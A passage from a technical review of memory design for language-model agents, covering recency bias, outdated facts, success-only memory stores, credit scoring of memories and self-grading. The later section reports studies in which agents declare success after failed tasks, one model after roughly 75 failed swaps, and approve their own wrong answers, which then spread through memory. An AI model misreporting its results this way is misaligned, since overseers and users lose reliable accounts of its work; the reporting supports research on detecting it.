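People fit the two rules about equally well, but every model configuration fit the last-outcome rule better. Some agreement would occur by chance. In the first version, for example, the last-outcome rule picks B about 90% of the time, and so did GPT-4o mini with the full list. Two players who each independently pick B 90% of the time would agree in 82% of rounds. GPT-4o mini agreed with the rule in 98% of rounds, so it was evidently responding to the last result.

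GPT-4o mini is a partial exception in the conversation format. Its choices there were closer to a different rule, which repeats a choice that was just rewarded and otherwise switches (88%). That rule also depends only on the previous round.

Following the last result can lower an agent's score. In the fourth version, both models in the conversation format matched the last-outcome rule every time. B wins half the rounds at random, so the models chose it about half the time and could expect 3.75 points per round, compared with 4.5 for always choosing B.

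The models' behaviour after a big loss is more worrying for an agent that has to learn from rare failures. When B lost 10 points in the first version, the models mostly avoided it in the next round. One round later, they chose B almost as if the loss had never happened. People were least cautious three rounds after the loss, and then became more wary. On average, both people and models chose as if rare events were rarer than they are, but the models usually did so to a greater degree.

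Even a complete record in the prompt didn't remove the bias, although Gemini did better with the list than without it. A developer could therefore correct the retrieval score and supply a balanced set of episodes, and the agent could still base its decision on the last one. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models. The experiment also used payoffs rather than written episodes, which usually give reasons for an outcome.

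Position in the prompt can matter as well as time. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a card game in which a model repeatedly picks from several decks and learns which ones pay. The model strongly preferred certain decks in the very first round, before it had any results to learn from. Periodically shuffling the decks reduced this bias but did not remove it. An early choice that seems learned from experience could therefore be a reaction to the layout.

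### Old facts, new facts and the order they appear in

Agents have a good reason to prefer new information, since older facts can become outdated. The cyclist Peter Sagan rode for the team Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If an agent stored both facts and somebody asks which team Sagan rides for now, both match the question about equally well, so a similarity search can't reliably pick out the current one.

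*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often retrieval ranks an outdated fact above the current one, using 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020 and reporting results on 468 of them. Similarity search put an outdated fact first 53% of the time and the current one 46% of the time. Adding a recency term to the score, much as Generative Agents does, raised the share of current facts to 78%. Taking the two closest matches and putting the newer one first raised it to 93%. As with salience, recency seems to work best for choosing among memories that are already relevant.

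Then Murshed gave the top five results to a language model and asked it the question. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, answered 56% of questions correctly with plain similarity search, but only 33% with the newer fact moved to the top. GLM-4.6 improved, but only from 61% to 68%.

The order of the results explains much of the drop. When Murshed reversed the same five results, the effect of the recency fix on Qwen changed from a loss of 22.9 points to a gain of 13.9. A natural explanation is that the model treated the list as a history and took the last result as the most recent. Murshed tested the reversal only on Qwen and doesn't claim to know why the two models differ.

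Another comparison shows how much the lower-ranked results matter. Two versions of the memory system ranked the same correct fact first for each of 468 questions, so a developer who checked only the top result would have rated them equal. But one version had also kept outdated facts, which filled some of the lower ranks. With that version, Qwen answered 33% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 68%. Both models answered 98% correctly with the version that didn't keep outdated facts.

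Murshed's simple remedy was to print the year next to each stored fact. Qwen's accuracy with plain similarity search then rose to 96%, and moving the newer fact to the top no longer made any real difference, because the model could identify the current fact from the dates. This depends on the dates being right, and some memory products don't return them. It also covers only simple facts that are true until a new one replaces them, whereas the date of an episode doesn't show whether its lesson still applies.

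An old preference can still influence an agent's answer after the agent acknowledges the updated one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too much to remembered preferences, includes such cases.

### When old memories are worse than none

Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a series of tasks in which the correct tool changed partway through, with no visible sign. An append-only memory, which keeps every record in use, performed well while the old tool worked. After the change, it succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for no memory. A system that revoked contradicted records succeeded on 95%.

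A fixed program made the choices in this test, so the figures compare memory rules and don't measure how readily a language model follows outdated advice. Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η the chance that it then follows the record, and b the benefit from records that are still correct. Memory is harmful when

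ξ × η > b

If an agent retrieves outdated records half the time and follows them in 60% of those cases, its correct records have to improve success by at least 30 points to break even.

Ranking by recency also stayed near 21%, as did a rule that kept only the newest record for each kind of task. That rule recorded only successes. After the reversal the old tool kept failing, but the failures left no record. The newest record was therefore still a success with the old tool, and favoring recent records could not correct it.

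The revoking system counts failures as well. For each record it keeps the number of supporting results s and contradicting results f, and estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes a record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. That test alone would be slow, because a tool with ten successes would need 25 failures in a row before its record was revoked. So a second test looks only at recent results and revokes the record if there are at least three and fewer than 34% were successes. Favoring recent results is right here, because a tool with ten old successes and three new failures still has a 77% success rate overall, even if it has stopped working.

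Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model with updated facts that were stated outright. The revoking system and replacing each old fact with the new one both gave 89% correct answers. Append-only memory, which ignores age, gave 58%. Ranking by recency did worse, at 51%, presumably because many questions needed facts that were old but still true.

Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, use employment to explain the difference between outdated facts and old facts that are still true. If a person changes jobs, the new employer replaces the old one. But an older note giving the new employer's location is still correct, and the agent may need it to work out which city the person works in. A recency term lowers the score of both old notes. Li and Li's system instead keeps everything, groups facts by subject, and hides a fact only if a newer one in the same group replaces it.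 If somebody asks about the person's previous job, the system makes the old employer available again.

With one model, this system answered 94% of questions about updated knowledge correctly. When Li and Li stopped it from hiding replaced facts, accuracy fell to 60%. Keeping older facts accessible also helped, though much less. Blocking access to them lowered accuracy by about 3 points on the same questions and 9 on a test that required combining several facts.

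Permanently overwriting the old fact is simpler, but it can go wrong. *MoM* (2026) tested Mem0, a widely used memory system, and found that its share of outdated answers rose from 44% to 59% as the history grew about fortyfold. Mem0 made the required change in only 8.6% of cases, so the problem was usually that it didn't overwrite the old fact at all. But when an update went wrong, nothing remained to distinguish the old value from the new one. A system that ranked old values lower instead of deleting them kept outdated answers to between 4% and 7%.

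### How fast should old evidence fade?

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) contains the best direct test of decay. Its agent can read past trajectories as they are, or first write out a pattern to imitate, a plan, or a set of warnings. It chooses among these four methods based on how well each worked on similar tasks, giving older results less weight. A result t steps older than the newest one it has found counts γ^t as much, where γ is the recency decay factor.

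They tried four values of γ with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, on household tasks in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld) and on a simulated online shop (WebShop):

| Decay factor γ | Household tasks solved | Shopping tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no decay) | 88.7% | 48.7% |
| 0.998 | 96.0% | 54.0% |
| 0.990 | 87.3% | 44.7% |
| 0.980 | 90.0% | 48.7% |

Mild decay was best on both. If each task counts as one step, a result loses half its weight after about 346 tasks with a factor of 0.998, and after about 34 with a factor of 0.98. The ranking of the other values is less convincing. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and success fell at 0.990 and rose again at 0.980, which is hard to explain except by chance.

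The decay applied only to feedback about the four methods and did not affect which trajectories the agent retrieved. Wang and colleagues argue that old feedback on a method can become unrepresentative as the memory grows, even if the trajectory behind it is still a useful example. So the experiment supports discounting old feedback a little, but not ranking old trajectories lower in retrieval.

Faster decay is dangerous for rare events. Suppose a failure happens once every 200 tasks, a true rate of 0.5%, and an agent estimates the rate from its full history, giving older tasks less weight. If each task counts 0.98 times as much as the one after it, the estimate is 2% right after a failure and falls to 0.04% just before the next one. The agent first overestimates the risk fourfold and later underestimates it more than tenfold. With a factor of 0.998, the estimate stays between 0.6% and 0.4%,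 but the agent needs hundreds of tasks to detect a real change in the rate.

No single rate suits everything in a store. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, take their inspiration from scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. The jays look for hidden worms while the worms are still fresh, and go for peanuts once the worms have had time to rot. In the software version, a model estimates how perishable each memory is when it is saved. The memory's usefulness then falls with its age t as

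exp(−π × t / τ)

where π is the perishability, between 0 and 1, and τ is how long the memory should stay useful. General knowledge has a π of about 0.05 and passing details about 0.9. With τ set to ten days for both, a 30-day-old memory keeps 86% of its value in the first case and 7% in the second.

On a test with time intervals the system had not seen before, removing this kind of decay cut its advantage by a factor of 5.7. But the gains shrank with stronger models and became losses on tasks that involved replacing old facts with new ones. Perishability is a prediction, and a fact expected to last a long time can still change soon.

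Agents' recall doesn't have to get worse as material ages. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked agents the same questions again up to 80 sessions later. Systems that kept as much recent history as would fit in the prompt lost the older sessions, while a retrieval system's accuracy hardly depended on how old the question was. Designers who do want some decay can limit the damage as Liu and colleagues do, by letting importance decline over time only to a set minimum, so that a useful memory never disappears from the ranking entirely.

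It is hard for an agent to tell whether anything has changed since a failure it remembers. It should discard the warning about the lost customer records once a developer has fixed the fault, even if the warning is only a day old. Until then, the warning is as useful after a month as it was on the first day. The agent can't tell whether the fault has been fixed from the warning's age alone, or from a month of successful work that didn't involve moving a database.

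## Why do successful episodes crowd out failures?

Many memory systems store only successful runs, so they would never have ranked the failed database move. Systems that do store failures often rank them lower or delete them first. Once a memory has been used in a few successful runs, scoring rules also tend to rank it above memories the agent has never tried.

### A success shows what to do

Designers have a practical reason to prefer successes, which narrow down what the agent should do more than failures. A task with ten steps and five options at each step has about 9.8 million possible sequences. A successful run gives the agent a sequence that works, while a failed run rules out only one sequence and usually doesn't show which step was wrong.

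*AdaMEM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) fills its agent's memory only with successful runs. The agent finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of a task, so it can't tell which steps of a failed run were good. For every step of a successful run, the program stores the situation, the action, and the rest of the run, so the agent can later look up a similar situation and see a way from there to the goal.

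Demonstrations can help a lot, even with a current model. *RoboARCade* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on controlling robots, using five tasks it could partly do. Adding one successful episode of the same task to the prompt raised the average score from 53.5% to 73.0%. Failures were useful too. On a task the model had failed five times out of five, instructions written from those failures raised its success rate to 60%, though on only five new trials. But the failures first had to be turned into instructions, while the successful episode could go into the prompt unchanged.

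### Storing only what worked

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, an agent that plays Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, runs it in the game, and revises it using the game's messages and any errors. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task. If so, the program goes into a skill library, from which the agent retrieves the five most relevant programs for each new task. If four rounds of revision don't produce a working program, the agent moves on to another task. The failed task's name stays on a list that helps choose future tasks, but its code never enters the library.

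With the library, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting for each of four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, compared with 26 to 36 without it. Code suits this kind of storage better than most material, because a program that works once in Minecraft has a good chance of working again.

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) applied a similar filter to an agent that uses websites. A model extracts reusable routines from past runs and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with general placeholders. When no human examples are available, another model judges each run, and only the runs it labels successful produce routines. The agent solved 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without human-written routines. More than 500 runs still failed, and with an accurate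 judge, none of them would have added anything to memory.

Judging each run as a whole also discards its useful parts. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that a failed run can contain steps worth repeating, and a successful one can contain mistakes worth avoiding. According to *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), Agent Workflow Memory has no way to learn from recoveries or from runs that succeeded inefficiently.

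In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a memory that draws on both successful and failed runs. After each run, a model judges whether the run succeeded and writes several short lessons. These lessons describe strategies to reuse if the run succeeded, or pitfalls to avoid if it failed. They then compared three memory designs on WebArena's shopping tasks, building each memory first from successes alone and then from both successes and failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they used, solved 39.0% of these tasks with no memory.

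| Memory design | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank (lessons) | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (routines) | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Synapse (full trajectories) | 40.6% | 41.7% |

Most of ReasoningBank's improvement, 7.5 of 10.7 points, came from successful runs. Adding failed runs gained another 3.2 points, or six of the 187 tasks, and some of that could be chance. Agent Workflow Memory solved four fewer tasks with failures included, probably because it treats every run, even a failed one, as a source of routines to copy. A designer who tried adding failures to a similar system could reasonably decide to leave them out. The labels were also unreliable, since the model judging whether runs succeeded was right only 72.7% of the time.

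### What a store of successes can't reveal

A store that keeps only successes has a survivorship problem. The number of records it holds for a method is

stored successes = attempts × success rate

and the store doesn't hold the number of attempts. Suppose an agent has tried method A 100 times and succeeded 20 times, and has tried method B 10 times and succeeded 9 times. The store holds 20 records of A and 9 of B. If four of these come back at random, between two and three of them will be about A on average, although B is far more reliable. Judged by the records alone, both methods have worked every time.

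An agent that goes back to a bad option because its failures left no record shows roughly the reverse of the hot stove effect. Counting attempts would correct the agent's estimate of the success rate, even if the system deleted the logs of the failed runs. But the agent could not learn from the count under what conditions the method fails.

A stored success can be weak evidence that a method is reliable. In a robot experiment in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), an agent with a fixed memory attempted a nut-tightening task 20 times, succeeding 14 times and failing 6. In all 20 attempts, more than half of the points the robot moved through were close to coordinates in its memory, so the agent was using much the same method whether it succeeded or failed. A system that saved only successes would have added 14 records supporting that method and no record of the six failures. Across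 all tasks, 41 of the 93 failures replayed stored coordinates in this way.

The same experiment shows that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from a success. In four of seven successful training runs where the task was to put a pen in a holder, the simulator registered success while the robot was making a late adjustment to a pen that already seemed to be in place. The memory then included advice to make late adjustments, with a note that they might not have caused the success. With this advice, the agent succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. Failed runs that included the same adjustment would have been the obvious evidence against the advice.

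### Ranking and deleting by past success

A system can store failures and still rarely retrieve them. *Robota-Embed* (2026), a memory for robots, can add a bonus to the retrieval scores of successful episodes while leaving those of failed episodes unchanged. Because a ranking depends only on the differences between scores, adding 0.1 to every success has the same effect as subtracting 0.1 from every failure. Before the bonus is added, a failure must score more than 0.1 higher than a success to rank above it.

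When a store has limited room, past success can also decide what the system deletes. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this with a rule called TraceRetain. It gives each memory a score that is a weighted sum of several features:

- whether the episode succeeded, and in how few steps
- its age
- how often and how recently the agent retrieved it
- how specific it is, and how much it duplicates other memories
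- how similar it was to the tasks that retrieved it
- how useful it proved in those tasks

When the store is full, the program deletes the memory with the lowest score. In one version, Reddy set the score's weights by hand to favour successful, specific and often-used memories. In another, a search tried many combinations of weights on 20 tasks and refined the best ones.

A memory like that of the lost customer records would score low under the hand-set weights because it is a month old, it records a failure, and, if nobody has moved a database since, the agent hasn't used it. Its main advantage is that it is specific.

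Reddy ran the agent with GPT-5 mini on household tasks in ALFWorld. On two ordinary series of 100 tasks, the agent solved an average of 86 without memory and 97.5 with a memory that kept everything. TraceRetain with hand-set weights also averaged 97.5 while storing only 50 episodes. But the choice of what to delete made little difference, since deleting the oldest episode each time averaged 96 and deleting episodes at random gave 96 in both series. Only a few of the agent's 100 episodes were failures, so a rule for deleting failures could remove very little.

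To create a harder case, Reddy added three artificial failures after every real episode. Each had the same task description as the real episode, so a similarity search couldn't tell them apart. Reddy then measured retrieval precision, the share of the five retrieved memories that were relevant.

| What the store keeps | Precision, ordinary series | Precision, with added failures | Tasks solved, with added failures |
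|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20.2% | 12.4% | 95 of 100 |
| The newest 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 94 of 100 |
| 50 chosen by TraceRetain, hand-set weights | 16.1% | 15.4% | 96 of 100 |
| 50 chosen by TraceRetain, searched weights | 16.9% | 16.6% | 97 of 100 |

Without memory, the agent solved 88. Only the two TraceRetain versions improved on that by a statistically significant margin, but the four memories differ too little to rank.

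The more impressive precision figures partly follow from how precision is defined. A memory counts as relevant only if its episode succeeded, so a failed attempt at the same task counts as irrelevant even if it explains what went wrong. Any rule that removes failures therefore tends to score well. In a separate test on 50 new tasks, the memory that kept everything had the highest precision, 45.2%, but solved 47 tasks, one or two fewer than the others. Reddy accordingly treats precision as a diagnostic and task success as the main result, and says that the test with added failures was built to favour this kind of rule. That test supports deleting failures when they flood the store with near-copies, but it does not show whether a real failure is worth one of the 50 places.

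### Earning credit through use

TraceRetain's features include how often the agent has retrieved a memory and how useful it was, and both can grow only through use. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026) observe in *MEMOIR* that memories an agent already retrieves get more opportunities to earn credit. An early advantage can therefore keep growing, as it can with a recency clock that restarts at each retrieval. Unlike the clock, though, credit depends on results, so a memory that leads to failures can lose its advantage.

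Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, studied this with a simple score called Memory Worth. Each memory has two counters, S for successes and F for failures. When an episode ends, the program adds to one of the counters of every memory it retrieved, dividing the credit or blame among them. The score is

Memory Worth = S / (S + F)

and it starts at 0.5 for a memory with no history. Keeping two counters also shows how much evidence is behind a score. A memory with 80 successes and 20 failures scores 0.8, and so does one with 8 and 2, but the first score is far more reliable.

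Simsek tested the score in a simulation without a language model. The simulation had 100 memories, each with a fixed usefulness between 0 and 1. In each of 10,000 episodes, the program drew eight memories at random, and the chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after all 10,000, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

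Learning is slow because all eight memories used in an attempt are credited with the same result. Replacing a worthless memory with a perfect one raises the chance of success by only 12.5 points. In the long run, a perfect memory should score about 0.56 and a worthless one about 0.44. The score can rank memories well even though a worthless memory still seems to work almost half the time.

In a later simulation, Simsek let the scores influence retrieval without causing a runaway loop. The program was more likely to draw memories with higher scores, but when those memories led to failures, their scores fell and it drew them less often. After 10,000 episodes the correlation was just under 0.90, slightly higher than with purely random retrieval. This held even when the program didn't reserve any retrievals for random exploration.

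The conditions were favourable, though, because the usefulness of each memory never changed and the simulator reported every outcome correctly. An agent that grades its own work, by contrast, can mistake a failure for a success and credit a memory for it. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) treats such a grade as a reward signal once it affects which memories the agent reuses. The loop was also weak. With scores between about 0.44 and 0.56, Simsek's setting made the program less than 1.5 times as likely to draw the best memory as the worst, so every memory kept getting chances.

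A strict ranking gives no such chances. Suppose memory A leads to success 70% of the time and memory B 90% of the time. Both start with a score of 0.5, the agent uses A first, and it switches only if A's score drops below B's. It tries B only if A's failures at some point outnumber its successes, which has a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 43%. In the other 57% of cases, it uses A forever and never learns that B is better. The correction in Simsek's loop removes memories that mostly lead to failure, but it can't reveal the value of a memory that the agent never retrieves.

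Even retrieved memories can be scored unfairly, and warnings seem especially vulnerable. In another of Simsek's simulations, 30 specialist memories had a high usefulness of 0.85 but came up only in hard tasks, where the base chance of success was 28%, compared with 78% in easy tasks. The difficulty of those tasks lowered the specialists' scores, and the correlation between score and usefulness fell to about −0.33, so ranking memories by score was worse than not ranking them at all. Counting only hard tasks raised the correlation to just 0.14. A warning about moving databases would have the same problem if the agent retrieved it only for risky moves. It could prevent several disasters and still have a worse record than a note about copying images.

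A small test with real text checked whether Memory Worth responds when facts become outdated. The store held 20 sentences, including facts about Czechoslovakia that were correct for only the first 100 episodes. The score for those facts fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 by episode 3,000. The score can therefore follow a change when the feedback is clear, but the program judged success by matching keywords, so the test doesn't show how well the score would perform with a working agent.

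### Giving unused memories a chance

MEMOIR counters the advantage of often-used memories by adding a bonus for those the agent has rarely seen. It is a memory system for answering questions about long conversations, so it mostly stores remarks and facts rather than records of tasks. After each answer, it estimates each retrieved memory's contribution from the share of the memory's words that appear in the answer. It then raises that memory's importance, by less for memories lower in the ranking.

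In MEMOIR, a memory's importance can rise but never fall. Anand and colleagues chose this because a fact that has been useless for ten sessions may become essential in the eleventh. When they let importance decay or take negative updates, the system found 4.6 to 5.9 points less of the evidence for questions that combine several facts. But without a way to lower importance, MEMOIR lacks the correction in Simsek's loop. It gives memories no credit when the model isn't confident in its answer, but a confident wrong answer can still strengthen the memories used to produce it.

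The bonus for a memory is

bonus = 0.05 × √( log(1 + t) / (1 + n) )

where t is the number of questions so far and n is how often the agent has retrieved the memory. After 100 questions, a memory that has never come up gets 0.107 and one that has come up 20 times gets 0.023. The bonus for an unused memory keeps growing, but slowly, and reaches only 0.152 after 10,000 questions.

This bonus is small compared with what past use can add to a memory's score. In MEMOIR's retrieval score, full importance doubles the part that comes from similarity. A memory with a similarity of 0.5 can therefore gain 0.5 from past use, nearly five times the bonus for an unused memory after 100 questions. The bonus can change the ranking when scores are close, but it won't lift an unused memory above a well-established one that matches the question equally well.

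Anand and colleagues tested the system on 1,905 questions about ten long dialogues and measured what share of the relevant evidence appeared in the top five results. That share was 58.8% without credit for past use. Credit alone raised it by 0.42 points, which could be chance. Adding the bonus brought the gain to 1.13 points, or 1.50 when the program also checked the model's confidence. This suggests that exploration helps, but the researchers didn't directly test whether the bonus improved on credit alone.

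Other systems explore too. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses lessons by their similarity to the task and their past usefulness, and adds a similar bonus for lessons the agent has rarely used. Because it writes lessons from failures as well as successes, the bonus can help the agent retrieve a warning it has rarely used. In *The Retriever Should Remember*, Feng, Ding and Fan (2026) have a model rate the relevance of a sample of the memories that a search returns. They take half the sample from outside the most similar memories, because otherwise the system would learn only about those the search already ranked highest.

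*Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) uses chance instead of a fixed bonus. The program draws a random value for each memory from the range in which its usefulness probably lies, then ranks the memories partly by these values. A little-used memory has a wide range, so it occasionally ranks above an established one. The system also adjusts credit for the difficulty of each task, which could protect specialist memories like those that did badly in Simsek's simulation.

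A drawback of exploration is that it can give credit to memories that didn't help. If the agent retrieves an irrelevant memory alongside a good one and the task succeeds, both gain credit. *RoMeRL* (2026) calls this the memory-reward trap. Simsek simulated an extreme case with one memory of usefulness 0.90 and another of 0.05. When the program always retrieved them together, both ended with a score of about 0.49. When it retrieved the good one alone in 10% of episodes, the scores were still almost equal, at 0.496 and 0.490, and a clear gap appeared only at around 30%. The threshold would differ in other settings, but an agent has to vary which memories it retrieves together to learn which ones help.

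## What happens when an agent grades its own episodes?

Ranking memories by past success works only if the record of what succeeded is accurate, and many agents write that record themselves. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, tested one such agent on household chores. A language model controlled a simulated one-armed robot in a kitchen and living room. To end a task, the model filed a report summarizing its actions and judging whether it had succeeded. The report went into a memory store that the model could search when a similar task came up.

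The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which requires setting one of them down somewhere else first. The simulator tracked where every object was, so the researchers could compare each agent's verdict with the real outcome. GPT-4.1 completed 44% of its swaps, Qwen3 Coder 66%, DeepSeek V3.1 76%, and Claude 4 Sonnet all 16 swaps it tried. The other three models reported success after some of their failures. DeepSeek reported success every time, including after about 75 failed swaps.

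Giving the models up to three earlier episodes had no clear effect on how often they succeeded. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, while Qwen got slightly better at the first task and slightly worse at the second. Shaji and colleagues suspect that false labels in memory caused this, but they didn't run a comparison with correct labels. The models did take fewer actions when they had memory.

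### Why agents store their own verdict

In a simulator or a benchmark, a program can check the agent's work against a known answer. In ordinary use there is often no known answer. For example, a clinician asks how many patients received an antibiotic because she doesn't know. The user may notice a mistake weeks later or never, but the agent has to label the episode when the task ends. Developers therefore have a model grade the work, often the same model that did it.

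Some failures are hard for the agent to detect. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a run can look successful even if the agent never saved its edits or an operation failed without a warning. An agent that checks its own log will find the edit there and may conclude that the job is done.

Newer models also misjudge their own results. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks in which some actions silently failed. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they often didn't notice when earlier progress was lost. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

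### The Echo Gap

A false grade does more damage in memory than in a one-off report, because it can affect every later task that uses the episode. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues analyse this in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. They give each episode a self-grade r and a true outcome U, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The agent never sees U. The self-grade bias is

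b = r − U

An answer graded 0.8 has a bias of 0.8 if it is wrong and −0.2 if it is right.

They define the Echo Gap by two conditions. Wrong episodes get grades that are too high on average, and the most overrated wrong episodes have the most influence on later tasks. If n is how often the agent reuses an episode, the conditions are

average of b among wrong episodes > 0

covariance of b and n among wrong episodes > 0

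The first condition almost always holds. If grades run from 0 to 1, no wrong episode can have a negative bias, so a single wrong episode graded above 0 makes the average positive. The size of the bias is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions as right, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The researchers checked the answers slightly differently for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. In one store of 300 answers by Haiku, the model approved 144, but only 15 of those were right.

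The second condition turns a grading error into a feedback problem, and whether it holds depends heavily on how the memory is designed. A wrong episode's bias equals its grade, so any system that retrieves highly graded episodes more often will tend to meet the condition.

### Two ways a false grade gains influence

An episode's influence is the chance that the agent retrieves it times the trust the agent places in it. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that inflated grades can raise either factor.

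For retrieval, suppose the chance of picking an episode is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its stored grade. The number T controls how strict the ranking is, and a small T means that the program nearly always picks the highest grades. The store has W wrong episodes and R right ones, and every right episode has a grade of 1. An honest grader gives the wrong ones 0, so their share of retrieval is

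W / (W + R × exp(1/T))

An inflated grader gives them b, and their share becomes

W × exp(b/T) / (W × exp(b/T) + R × exp(1/T))

Inflation multiplies the weight of each wrong episode by exp(b/T). Wrong episodes' share of the total weight grows by a smaller factor because the total also increases, but that factor is close to exp(b/T) when wrong episodes are rare.

Suppose an agent has 10 wrong episodes and 90 right ones, with b = 0.8 and T = 0.2. Then exp(1/T) is about 148.4 and exp(b/T) is about 54.6. With honest grades, the wrong episodes' share is 10 / (10 + 13,357), or 0.075%. With inflated grades, it is 546 / (546 + 13,357), or 3.9%, about 52 times as much.

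This compares the self-grader with a perfect grader. A program that ignored grades would retrieve wrong episodes 10% of the time, which is their share of the store, so even the inflated grades prevent more than half of those retrievals. Under the theorem's assumptions, ranking by self-grades is never worse than ignoring them, because every right episode has the top grade. Real graders, however, also mark down right answers. In a store of 50 factual answers, only four were right, and none was among the ten with the highest grades, though with so few right answers this could be chance.

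Many agents retrieve by similarity alone, so grades don't affect which episodes they see. But if the prompt shows each episode's grade, the model may rely more on those marked as correct. Let τ(Q) be the trust it places in an episode with grade Q. Inflation then multiplies the influence of a wrong episode by

τ(b) / τ(0)

If a model follows 60% of the episodes marked correct and 20% of those marked wrong, mistakenly marking an episode correct triples the chance that the model follows it. If the system also ranks episodes by grade, the total effect is this factor multiplied by the increase in the episode's chance of being retrieved. A system that neither ranks by grades nor shows them to the model avoids both effects, although the model can still copy a mistake from an episode it retrieves.

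### Does the store keep getting worse?

New answers go back into the store, so mistakes could build up over time. Asadolahi and colleagues model this with p, the share of approved episodes that are wrong. They assume that the agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the rate with a clean store and κ measures how much wrong memories hurt. If the grader approves wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s, the share of wrong answers among newly approved episodes is

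q = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The share of wrong episodes in the store stops changing when it equals the share of wrong episodes among those newly approved (q = p). For an agent that writes database queries, the paper reports a 32% error rate when no stored episodes are wrong (e₀ = 0.32). This rate rises by 0.38 percentage points for each percentage point of wrong episodes in the store (κ = 0.38). The agent approves 76% of its wrong episodes (ℓ = 0.76) and 90% of its correct ones (s = 0.90). These values predict that 45% of approved episodes will be wrong, and the actual figure was 42%. If wrong episodes in the store did not raise the error rate (κ = 0), the prediction would be 28%. The paper concludes that errors compound through memory.

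However, the same agent without any memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With that error rate and the same grader, the formula gives 43% of approved answers as wrong, even with no feedback. The 28% prediction is low because it uses the error rate on questions for which the agent retrieved no falsely approved episodes, and those questions were probably easier. Similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons, so a wrong answer to a similar question can indicate that the new question is hard without causing the agent to get it wrong. The link between wrong memories and errors held within each of three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad.

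Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, give more direct evidence that a store can reinforce its own errors. They had models answer questions using a store of records and write their answers back to it, without deleting anything. In the main experiment, 90% of the records were false at the start. Most stores either largely recovered or became almost entirely false, so few were near the average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the false version prevailed in all 20 runs.

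The outcome depended mainly on how readily a model copied false records. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the real facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A typical agent's store starts out in much better condition than the ones tested. The experiment also drew records at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the results considerably.

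Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that admitted new records only if they passed a self-consistency test. This raised the share of false records to 99.3% for every model. When most of what a model reads is false, its consistent answers are likely to be false too.

### Why a stronger judge may not help

The obvious remedy is to have a better model check the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on the store of 300 Haiku answers. A checker is useful only if its score V tracks the true value U and its error, V − U, is unrelated to the bias in the original grade. They call the second requirement the Error-Independence Assumption.

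They tested each checker on both requirements. They then used it to lower suspicious grades and measured how much this raised the correlation between stored grades and the truth, which started at 0.22.

| Checker | Correlation of its score with truth | Correlation of its errors with self-grade bias | Improvement in stored grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
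| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Checker that looks up facts | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

The larger GPT models tracked the truth better than the smallest one, but their errors were also more closely related to Haiku's. Averaging the models didn't help, because the two strongest models' errors had a correlation of 0.69. When all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

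Some algebra shows why shared errors matter. Suppose a correction moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way toward the checker's score. Split the checker's error into βb, the part that repeats the original bias, and an unrelated part η. The variance of the bias after the correction is

(1 − α(1 − β))² × Var(b) + α² × Var(η)

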